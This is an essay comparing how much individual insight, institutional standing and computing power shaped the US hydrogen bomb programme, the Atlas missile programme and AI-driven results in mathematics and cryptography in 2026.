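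In her *Conclusion*, Fitzpatrick calls computing an "overwhelming critical problem" for the project but denies that it slowed the programme as a whole. She notes that computing was one of several obstacles, and that teams of people did most of the arithmetic for the thermonuclear device the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

The Soviet comparison shows only that a country could build a different and less powerful weapon without fast computers. Bethe, who chaired the committee that analysed the 1953 test, did not consider the device a true hydrogen bomb. The Soviet programme used computers more after 1953, before it tested a device that he did consider one.

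Fitzpatrick's conclusion still seems mostly right, because the machines that Los Alamos lacked in the 1940s would have been used to calculate a scheme that could not work. They could have saved time by exposing the failure sooner, but so could a few more people like Ulam and Everett. The lack of a workable idea was the bottleneck until March 1951, after which computing mattered more. The new machines did in days what would have taken months with the methods of 1947, which were close to the punched-card methods used during the war. Bethe says the programme used the new machines to the limit.

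She also objects to the question of why the bomb took so long, which she attributes to the Air Force and to Teller and other critics of Los Alamos. People who ask it assume that somebody knows how long the bomb should have taken. The time other countries took to build one gives at least a rough idea.

### The Soviet and British bombs

The Soviet government set up a group under the physicist Igor Tamm in June 1948, and one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, soon proposed the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Soviet physicists reached an idea comparable to Teller and Ulam's in the spring of 1954. Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and its scientists seem to have had a comparable idea by early 1956, though the exact date is harder to establish.

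| Country | Start of work to idea | Idea to full test | First atomic test to full hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly 9 years | 20 months | 88 months (1945–1952) |
| Soviet Union | Nearly 6 years | About 20 months | 75 months (1949–1955) |
| Britain | Under 2 years | About 2 years | 61 months (1952–1957) |

Teller's claim of four lost years fits the last column of the table poorly. It implies that the Americans should have needed only 40 months, much less than the other two countries took, even though both had the advantage of knowing that somebody had already succeeded. China took 32 months, but that was in the 1960s, and France, which started at about the same time as China, took 102. A delay of about a year would fit the table much better.

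The Soviet case also supports Bethe's view of the limits of government backing. Stalin's government gave its bomb programme everything it could, and its physicists still took almost six years to find the idea. They had less reason to look for it than the Americans, because Sakharov's design was promising and did work. But a second Soviet group spent years on a scheme much like Teller's and gave it up only around the beginning of 1954. In both countries, physicists found the better idea within a year of recognising that this kind of scheme had failed.

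That pattern mildly supports Teller's side of the argument, since it suggests that finding the failure earlier might have led to the idea sooner. The British result also supports his side, because a fairly small group found a comparable idea in under two years, which would be surprising if it had been a miracle. But by 1954 everyone knew that very powerful hydrogen bombs existed, so British and Soviet physicists could be sure that there was something to find. Teller and Ulam had no such assurance, and in the summer of 1950 Bethe was still hoping to prove that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb.

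It is also uncertain how independent the later discoveries were. Chadwick describes them as independent. In a 1990 article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argue that Fuchs could have given the Soviet Union only the mistaken early scheme. They argue that if anyone gave away the real secret, it was the people who insisted on testing the new bomb as early as possible.

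### Building it without Teller

In September 1951 Los Alamos urged Teller to direct the theoretical work on Mike. He wanted to hold the test a few months earlier than the laboratory thought possible, and he believed some of the people he would have to work with were unfit for the job. Bradbury had also refused to let him direct the engineering. Teller left, and the work went on for more than a year without him.

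Chadwick gives Bradbury and Marshall Holloway most of the credit for getting Mike built. Holloway led its engineering and manufacture. Mark's theoretical division did much of the design, and Wheeler's group at Princeton calculated how the fuel would burn. The design ran into serious trouble in early 1952, but the laboratory solved the problems, finished the theoretical work by June and held the test exactly on schedule. Teller followed the test on a seismograph in California.

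Garwin thought the test would have come later if Teller had stayed, because Teller could not stop having new ideas and pressing them on the engineers. Whittle had caused similar trouble for Rover. Bethe complained that nine out of ten of Teller's ideas were useless, and said Teller needed people with better judgement, even if they were less gifted, to pick out the tenth.

Most of these judgements come from people who worked at Los Alamos and resented Teller's attacks on it. In 1952 he was campaigning in Washington for a second weapons laboratory, and Bethe says that the leading scientists lost precious time answering him. But the test date, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of Teller, shows that the laboratory could finish the work without him once he had explained the idea. He may still have been essential in the spring of 1951.

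Teller had also helped to choose his replacements. In October 1949, he had sent Bradbury a list of 28 scientists to recruit, including Garwin, then 21, who went on to play a central part in designing Mike.

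## Von Neumann, Gardner and Schriever in the Atlas missile programme

The Atlas was the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead more than 5,000 miles. The US Air Force committed to the project in March 1954, first flew an Atlas in June 1957 and put the first battery on duty in September 1959.

Three men usually get most of the credit for Atlas. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had urged Los Alamos to work on implosion, chaired the committee that recommended the missile. Trevor Gardner, a civilian Air Force official, set up the committee and used its report to win over his superiors. Bernard Schriever, an Air Force general, ran the programme. Von Neumann was extremely clever and well connected, so his success alone does not show whether his intelligence or his connections mattered more. Some of the less famous people involved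 are a useful comparison because they had good ideas but little standing.

### A lighter warhead

A rocket that has to reach a given speed with a given fuel needs a fixed ratio of fuel to everything else, so halving the load roughly halves the whole rocket. *Ballistic Missiles* (Neufeld, 1990), an official Air Force history, describes a 1951 contract for the aircraft maker Convair to study a missile whose load would be an 8,000-pound atomic warhead. The missile had to fly 5,000 nautical miles, and half of those fired had to land within 1,500 feet of the target. Schriever later told Congress that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines, and that nobody had a guidance system accurate enough for it.

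The hydrogen bomb eased both problems. The first full-scale device weighed 82 tons, but in March 1953 von Neumann and Edward Teller told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that a bomb weighing less than a ton would be possible by 1960. Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, reports that they expected it to explode with the force of a million tons of TNT, about fifty times the power of the warhead originally planned for Atlas. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly as the cube root of its power, so the new bomb could miss by about 3.7 times as far, 5,500 feet instead of 1,500, and do the same damage to its target.

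Schriever, then a colonel, heard the forecast only because he was at the meeting to talk about a bomber. In May he went to Princeton to check it with von Neumann, and Gardner made the same trip twelve days later.

Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, worked out what a lighter bomb would mean for the missile as a whole. He finished in November 1953 and briefed senior officers and von Neumann's committee in December. RAND published his report on 8 February 1954, two days before the committee delivered its own. Gainor gives the main figures from both:

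| | Earlier plan | Augenstein | Von Neumann's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | 3,000 pounds | 1,500 pounds | 1,500 pounds |
| Acceptable miss | 1,500 feet | 3,000 feet | 2 to 3 nautical miles |
| Missile ready | About 1965 | Before 1960 | 6 to 8 years after a new programme began |

The committee relaxed the accuracy requirement much further than the cube-root rule justified, so perhaps its members thought the old requirement was too strict anyway. Augenstein's date was right, with about four months to spare.

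Heat was also a problem. Tests showed that a sharp cone, which engineers had expected to stay fairly cool as it passed through the atmosphere, would melt. In the summer of 1952 H. Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, realised that a blunt shape would push a shock wave ahead of it and leave much of the heat in the air. Augenstein used this result. Gainor complains that most histories of Atlas barely mention Allen, although the director of Allen's agency thought the blunt shape and the lighter bomb had together made the missile possible.

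Edmund Beard, an earlier historian, blamed the slow start on officers who preferred bombers, and argued that atomic bombs light enough for a missile had looked feasible since 1948. Gainor replies that those bombs would not have been powerful enough to make up for a missile's poor accuracy. In the Soviet Union, the army controlled missiles and had no bombers to protect, yet the country also waited until it had tested a thermonuclear bomb. This suggests that Gainor is mostly right, although Stalin was also enthusiastic about bombers.

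The forecast probably saved about a year at most. American tests in the Pacific, which began on 1 March 1954, proved that lightweight hydrogen bombs worked, so by that summer anyone with access to the results could have drawn the same conclusion. The Air Force would then have needed some months to study the matter and decide. Von Neumann's own share of the time saved is smaller still, because Teller made the forecast with him and an Air Force panel had already suggested loosening the accuracy requirement in December 1952.

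### Why the conclusion carries von Neumann's name

Time's *Science* credited the forecast to "Von Neumann and his associates after long sessions with their calculating machines". This is fair about the bomb, since von Neumann had made the forecast months before Augenstein finished his analysis, but less fair to Augenstein's work on the missile, which the committee had heard about two months before it reported.

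Unlike Augenstein's report, the committee's was commissioned by Gardner, who was waiting to act on it. It also recommended a new organisation to build the missile. A historian looking for the start of the programme will naturally choose the document that led to orders. Fame may also have helped the committee's report, as it helped Vernon Smith's manuscript.

It is hard to tell whether Augenstein's report could have persuaded the Air Force by itself, because Gardner received it within days of the von Neumann committee's report. The nearest comparison is from December 1950, when RAND told the Air Force that progress in engines and guidance had made long-range missiles feasible. According to Neufeld, some officers called the conclusion "highly theoretical" and wanted an engineering study, and Convair got the contract for it. But RAND had a weaker case in 1950, because nobody yet knew how to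 make a hydrogen bomb.

Convair's engineers deserve some credit for persistence. After the Air Force cancelled their first long-range rocket project in 1948, they continued the work with company money and kept lobbying for a new contract, so the Atlas programme already had a design to improve in 1954.

### Gardner's committee

Gardner had run an electronics company before he joined the Air Force secretary's office in 1953, aged 37. Neufeld quotes a description of him as "sharp, abrupt, irascible, cold, unpleasant, and a bastard". The Air Staff, the headquarters officers who advised the chief of staff, wanted the Scientific Advisory Board to review long-range missiles. Gardner got permission for an independent committee instead, and in October 1953 he appointed von Neumann and ten others to it.

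Gardner later said he had chosen committee members who he hoped could influence sceptical officers. They included George Kistiakowsky of Harvard and Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both future presidential advisers. For technical support he passed over RAND, which he thought too close to the Air Force, and hired a new company founded by Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge. Both founders also sat on the committee, which recommended a new management agency, and their company got much of the resulting work. Gardner had known Ramo for years, and the aircraft industry understandably objected.

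Von Neumann brought intelligence as well as reputation to the committee. Its members split up to study three missiles, and one recalled that von Neumann then summed up so well that he convinced the others Atlas was the most promising. But he could not get everything he wanted. When his draft gave strong warnings about Soviet missiles, the other members insisted on milder language because the evidence was so thin, and he had to put his "grave concern" in a personal statement.

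Gardner turned the report into a plan costing $1.5 billion over five years. In March 1954 the Air Force's senior commanders endorsed it, partly because they feared the Army would get the missile if they refused. The Air Force secretary ordered the work to begin on 19 March, and on 14 May Atlas received the highest priority in the service.

### Up to the President

Atlas still had to compete with the other services' projects. In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned President Eisenhower of the risk of a surprise missile attack. Bowie's *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* (1955) notes that the panel wanted the ICBM to become a national effort of the highest priority. On 28 July Gardner and Schriever briefed Eisenhower and the National Security Council, with von Neumann's support.

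Eisenhower was hard to persuade. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records him saying, one week later, that he would want to leave for Argentina if each side could fire a thousand missiles a day. He wanted a few as a threat, but not a thousand or more. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, complained that a big rocket cost at least twice as much as an aeroplane and could be used only once.

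Eisenhower nevertheless agreed to the priority, and minutes published by NASA show that he amended the text himself on 5 September. The final version, dated 13 September, appears in the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960) and gives the ICBM the "highest priority above all others". It cites "known Soviet progress" as the reason, although Gainor shows that American officials knew very little about Soviet missiles.

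Von Neumann's reputation must have helped at the briefing, but Killian's panel had already made the same recommendation. Either alone might have been enough to win Atlas its priority. The priority mattered because it brought money before anybody had shown that the missile would work, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* explains. Frank Whittle had needed the same kind of early funding in 1930.

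### How Schriever ran the programme

Schriever took command of the new Western Development Division on 2 August 1954, in a former school in Inglewood, California. The Air Force normally gave development to one command and production to another, and spread technical decisions among laboratories that each handled one kind of component. Schriever instead put the people he needed in one place. He picked his own officers, and the production command sent contracting staff to work beside them. At monthly meetings known as Black Saturdays, managers reported problems and Schriever's senior staff assigned each one to somebody.

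Schriever's most disputed choice was to hire Ramo-Wooldridge for systems engineering, which means setting the requirements for each part and making sure the parts work together. Convair had expected to do this itself as the main contractor. Schriever doubted that Convair had enough good scientists, and he wanted a firm that would not profit from making the hardware. The Air Force therefore barred Ramo-Wooldridge from producing missile components without special permission.

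Convair campaigned against the arrangement, and RAND's own president argued that Atlas was ready for production and more studies would only delay it. Schriever's best answer was the nose cone. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers, working with nuclear scientists, found that a blunt nose cone would weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. The missile's launch weight then fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000. In both designs the rocket weighs 65 to 70 times as much as the nose cone, consistent with the fixed ratio. If Convair had gone straight into production, it would have made a missile almost twice as heavy as necessary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* dates the change from five engines to three to December 1954.

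Edward Hall, the most experienced rocket engineer on Schriever's staff, joined only on condition that Ramo-Wooldridge would have no authority over him. He later said that building a missile was not "a scientific job".

Schriever also ran development, production, base construction and training at the same time, a method he called concurrency. Engineers normally finished and tested a prototype before anyone built a factory. That order made less sense for missiles, because each test destroyed one and a long series of tests needed a production line anyway. Under concurrency, however, a late design change could make tools, finished missiles and even launch sites obsolete. Gardner thought the time saved was worth the expense and said they had to "buy time with money".

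Using duplicate suppliers was another way to save time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program* reports that between late 1954 and mid-1955 the Air Force brought in second contractors for the airframe, engines, guidance and nose cone. The second airframe became a separate missile, the Titan, which the Martin company began under an October 1955 contract.

Gardner defended the duplication as insurance. If two designs each have a 70% chance of working and fail for unrelated reasons, there is a 91% chance that at least one works. If they fail for the same reasons, the second adds nothing. According to a 1957 National Security Council record published by ICAAD, Wilson thought that if Atlas did not work, Titan would not either. His concern was reasonable, but the Air Force could still swap some parts between the missiles, and competition may have made the contractors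 work harder.

The last big change was to the approval process. By 1955 Schriever needed the agreement of dozens of offices, and a contract for an industrial facility took an average of 251 days after he had stated the requirement. He and Gardner showed the whole process to the new Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, who told them to find a way to shorten it. They formed a committee under Hyde Gillette, a budget official. Schriever sat on it and later admitted that they had "loaded" it with people who would give the right answers.

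Neufeld reports that the Gillette procedures cut the number of reviewing authorities from 42 to 10, and FAS's *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 1* gives the same figures. Wilson's department approved the procedures on 8 November 1955. Schriever then submitted one development plan a year to two committees, one in the Air Force and one in the Defense Department. Other commands had to support him but could not change the programme. By 1958 the 251 days had fallen to 43.

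Cutting back reviews also reduced scrutiny of the programme. The General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, complained in a report on the programme that the Air Force had illegally denied its request for internal Air Force reviews of progress and delays. Schriever's staff had also let so many design changes through without paperwork that by 1956 the contracts no longer matched the work, and the programme had large overruns with no money to cover them.

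### Costs and failures

Schriever (1957), in *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program*, called the effort the largest military development programme the country had undertaken in peacetime. At its height in 1958, Atlas employed more than 18,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists, and another 70,000 people in industry. In September 1956 Schriever asked for $1.67 billion for the 1958 fiscal year alone, more than Gardner's original estimate for five years, though by then Schriever was developing three missiles. Quarles made him cut this to $1.34 billion. In July 1957 Wilson announced a limit of $1 billion a year for all strategic missiles, even though Atlas kept its top priority.

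The first Atlas lifted off on 11 June 1957 and failed early in its flight. The second failed in September, and the third succeeded on 17 December. Three of the eight flights in the first series succeeded. In August 1958 an Atlas went through every step of a full-range flight for the first time. The first missiles went on duty in California in September 1959, a year later than Gardner had hoped.

The early missiles were not very reliable. In April 1960 one of Schriever's deputies estimated their reliability at 56%, while the Air Force was telling Congress it was nearly 80%. That October, officers of Strategic Air Command, which operated both the bombers and the missiles, said the early Atlases had had "zero probability" of being launched and hitting a target. These officers wanted more bombers, so they were not neutral, but there was other evidence of unreliability. An Atlas had exploded in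 March and destroyed its test facilities, and a Titan did the same in December.

Some of the failures came from Schriever's informal methods, which had saved time by removing paperwork. People had changed missiles on the launch pad without recording the changes, so the hardware no longer matched the drawings. His successors had to restore some of the paperwork through configuration control, in which a board had to approve every change and record its effects on the design, cost and schedule.

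### Korolev and the R-7

The Soviet Union approved its own ICBM, the R-7, on 20 May 1954. The missile's chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had survived Stalin's prison camps and ran a design bureau near Moscow. He had less access to political leaders than von Neumann did, and had met Stalin only once, but the minister of armaments supported him. In 1953 he got a shorter-range missile cancelled so that his bureau could concentrate on an intercontinental one.

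Korolev had planned for a three-ton warhead. Then the government asked Andrei Sakharov how much a future hydrogen bomb would weigh, and he said five or six tons, based on a design that did not work out. Korolev's bureau had to make the rocket much larger just as the Americans were making theirs smaller.

| | Atlas | R-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Go-ahead | 19 March 1954 | 20 May 1954 |
| Warhead assumed | 1,500 pounds | 5 to 6 tons |
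| First flight | 11 June 1957, failed | May 1957, failed |
| First successful flight | 17 December 1957, at less than full range | 21 August 1957, though the dummy warhead broke up |
| First full-range flight | August 1958, by Gainor's date | 21 August 1957 |
| First on duty | September 1959 | 1959 |

The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes American intelligence that the Soviet test range was 3,500 nautical miles long, so "full range" for the R-7 would have been well short of the 5,000 planned for Atlas. Still, the R-7 flew the length of that range a year before Atlas did the equivalent, and in October 1957 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

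Because of Sakharov's mistake, Korolev's R-7 was an excellent space rocket but a poor weapon. It needed such a huge launch pad that the Soviet Union built only six pads. As with the German and British jets, the side with the first impressive flight was not necessarily the first to have a useful force. Atlas took 39 months to reach a first flight and the R-7 took 36, so it is hard to argue that Schriever's methods were uniquely fast. But Korolev had already spent years building long-range rockets, while much of the American industry was new to them.

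### What someone without office could have done

Allen and Augenstein show that a person did not need high office to supply the important ideas. A more intelligent engineer in Allen's position might have thought of the blunt shape in 1950, and a better analyst might have redesigned the nose cone before Ramo-Wooldridge did. But Allen needed access to a supersonic wind tunnel, and Augenstein needed access to secret information about bombs, because even a brilliant outsider would not have known how quickly warheads were shrinking.

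It is less clear how much faster the engineering could have gone. In 1957 Eisenhower said the real bottleneck was "thinking out the problems", which suggests that cleverer engineers could have sped it up. A 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine argued nearly the opposite, that the programme needed very little new research and mostly applied existing knowledge. The failures of the Atlas D, the first operational version, support the article. Of 13 failures in one test series, five came from random faults in parts, four from mistakes by staff, two from engine trouble and only two from design flaws. Cleverer designers could have prevented the two design flaws and perhaps some of the engine trouble, but preventing most of the rest required better inspection and training.

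Only officials could have appointed the committee, moved money between budgets or told 32 authorities that they no longer had a say. The idea behind the Gillette procedures was so simple that any frustrated contractor could have proposed it, but it worked because Quarles and Wilson could order others to comply.

Schriever himself may have been replaceable. The Air Force first planned to give his job to James McCormack, a general who had already studied how to manage its research, and changed its mind only because McCormack was ill. McCormack would have had the same office, the same priority and much the same advisers.

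## AI results in mathematics and cryptography in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics and computer science and found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. These systems hold no office and have no reputation of their own, so they contributed mostly insight and calculation. But the companies that run them have high standing, and their staff usually chose the problems and announced the answers.

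### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which no real fluid can do. According to Quanta Magazine, this was one of six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

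On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations do allow such a "blow-up". In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest in motion. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches, and spins faster as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. The blow-up had to come from the fluid's own motion, because one caused by an infinite force would not count. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity (internal friction) must therefore become enormous yet cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

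OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. It had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. Its agents were copies of the model that could run code and message each other. They worked in groups, some trying to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others trying to prove the opposite. The staff also assigned some easier problems, including the blow-up question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

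Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff. They moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof and switched to a newer version of the model. They used another AI tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. An older model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Scientific American says this check "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct.

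### Better ideas or more attempts

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. This estimate is probably too high, because many agents joined only after the Euler proof. If the Euler group started with the others, only 38 hours were left after the proof, in which 10,000 agents would have done about 43 years of work.

Counting the agents' output gives a much higher figure. They produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. Chan and colleagues equate 500,000 tokens with a researcher's day, so this would be about 260,000 days of work, or about 1,000 years at 250 working days a year. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, which is consistent with the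 "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The size of the effort doesn't tell us whether a smaller one would have worked. Suppose that each agent works alone and has the same chance *p* of finding the proof. The chance that at least one of *n* agents finds it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

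| Chance for one agent | With 100 agents | With 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, because the idea is beyond the model | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |

In the middle row, the number of attempts decides the outcome. In the last row, most of the 10,000 agents are unnecessary.

The Euler result suggests that the new model's success did not depend only on the number of agents. A hundred agents took about 5,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent working continuously for seven months, to settle a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for generations. That is not many agents, so each must have been fairly good at finding the kind of ideas the proof needed. The agents working on Navier–Stokes then had the Euler proof to start from.

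The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, so a group of them may have put together ideas that no single agent would have had. To separate the effect of each agent's intelligence from the effect of their number, OpenAI would have to try 10,000 copies of an older model and 100 copies of the new one, and its account mentions neither test. The better model probably mattered more than the number of agents, since OpenAI could have afforded thousands of agents before August, though it may never have tried so many on this problem.

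OpenAI's staff managed the project by choosing the problems, dividing the work and moving resources to the most promising part of it. The rumour also gave them some reason to believe that there was something to find, much as British and Soviet physicists had known that hydrogen bombs existed.

### Where the method came from

The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and it was exaggerated. In their own time, the two had been developing an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which an outside force drives the fluid to blow up. In mid-August, with a lot of help from AI models, they obtained a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force, but they did not publish it until shortly before OpenAI's announcement. According to Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, Terence Tao,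 one of the best-known living mathematicians, then thought that the method was in principle not far from working for Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had turned to the problem only after hearing about this work. He knew of almost no one else trying the forced version, and he doubted that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked whether the company had trained on them. He says he does not know whether it did.

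OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before the pair released it. It says nobody accessed specific user data, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If that is right, the model cannot have learned from the August breakthrough, though it might have learned from earlier drafts.

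OpenAI could have reached the forced version without a leak, because the official problem statement allows an outside force and the company assigned a group of agents to every variant of the problem. Its Euler proof needs no outside force, so it is stronger than the result Buckmaster and Alpöge had. But OpenAI says the rumour prompted the effort, so the pair influenced at least its timing.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. Tao's post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes both proofs, which computers can check. Because the unforced Navier–Stokes proof also answers the prize question, the test of rediscovery suggests OpenAI saved about ten weeks.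 The true figure might be higher, because Buckmaster and Alpöge could study OpenAI's proof, or lower, if the dispute distracted them. This estimate covers only the time OpenAI's effort saved, and without AI both proofs would presumably have come much later.

Some mathematicians were more concerned about what the field had learned than about dates. In *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, Tao (2026) had warned on 3 September that a company might solve a problem with enormous computing power, hide its methods, and add almost nothing to mathematics. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed a letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and sharing understanding. OpenAI published a written proof and some of its working methods, so Tao's scenario came only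 partly true.

### An algorithm and two records

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables connecting towns. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades.

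In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their explanation that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that the three of them verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. The model's contribution was insight, since running the old algorithms on faster machines could not have produced the new one. The authors' work was still useful, because other people can build on an idea only if they understand it. They also put their names to the paper, so readers know whom to ask if a step looks wrong.

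The RSA records set in September came mostly from calculation throughput. RSA is a widely used form of cryptography that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into two primes. Since 2020, the largest published challenge number anyone had split was 829 bits (binary digits) long. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition split an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin, and on 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic split an 896-bit number with Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

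By the usual formula, an 896-bit number takes six or seven times as much computation as an 829-bit one. The agents did skilled programming, but other people had decided long before what to compute and how. Lu and Weis also needed many expensive processors, without which an equally clever person could not have set the record. Few people may have been trying, since the record stood for six years and then fell twice in 16 days.

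### HAWK and results that anyone can check

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to resist quantum computers, future machines that could break most signatures now in use. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the schemes that NIST, the US standards agency, was still considering.

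On 28 July Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the estimated work needed to break a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. Users could restore the lost security by doubling the size of the keys, but this would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

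Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave it project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One of the model's agents rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work.

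The model built on existing work. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, observes that the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. His colleague Daan van Gent believes that one of his attempts was missing only a modest step. Experts had not found the last step in two years of public review. A person reached similar results later in the same week as the model, which suggests that the model saved little time, but that person may have known by then that an attack existed.

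An outside cryptographer confirmed the attack on HAWK within about five hours of its appearance on NIST's public mailing list, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks to consider it. Even counting that time, they responded much faster than Frank Whittle's first backers, for whom he waited six years.

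Nobody had to argue for the attack because it came with a program. HAWK's designers had published a weakened version of the scheme as a challenge, and the program breaks it in a few hours. A sceptic can check this by running the program, without trusting Anthropic or following the mathematics.

Anthropic announced a second result on the same day. The model had improved an attack on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a standard cipher. A researcher had to supply some of the persistence, because the model kept concluding that the task was impossible until it was urged on. The attack is far too slow to run, so checking it means working through the analysis. The model found the attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green called the HAWK result very meaningful but was unsure how real the AES speed-up was. Both results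 had Anthropic's reputation behind them, so that reputation was evidently not enough to convince him, although he also had less reason to care about the AES result.

Anthropic's money, its access to a model that few outsiders could use, and the academics willing to review its work before publication probably helped too. A busy designer is also more likely to read an email from a leading AI company than one from a stranger. Still, a student with the same program could have posted it to the same mailing list, and HAWK would probably have been withdrawn a few days or weeks later. Earlier in NIST's search for new standards, researchers completely broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop, without help from a famous AI company.

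This advantage may shrink as more results arrive. Green finds that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real, and thinks that checking is now the bottleneck. Lean helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it has checked the right theorem. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues, reviewers treated the same manuscript very differently depending on whose name it carried. The author's name should hardly affect how people judge a program they can run to see whether it breaks a key, but it may strongly affect whose program they run first.

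### The December statement

*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, called for an immediate move to newer cryptography after private warnings from AI companies. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies also signed, supported the government's advice in two sentences. It gave no technical reasons, and outsiders had no code they could run to check the warnings.

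Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that while testing unreleased models they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer standards. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

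| Result | What outsiders can do | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| RSA records | Multiply two numbers | Almost nothing |
| HAWK | Run a program for a few hours | The estimates for larger keys, unless they study the paper |
| Navier–Stokes | Have a computer check the proof | How OpenAI's agents found it |
| Weakened AES | Study the analysis for weeks | The speed-up, unless they do |
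| December weaknesses | Nothing yet | Everything |

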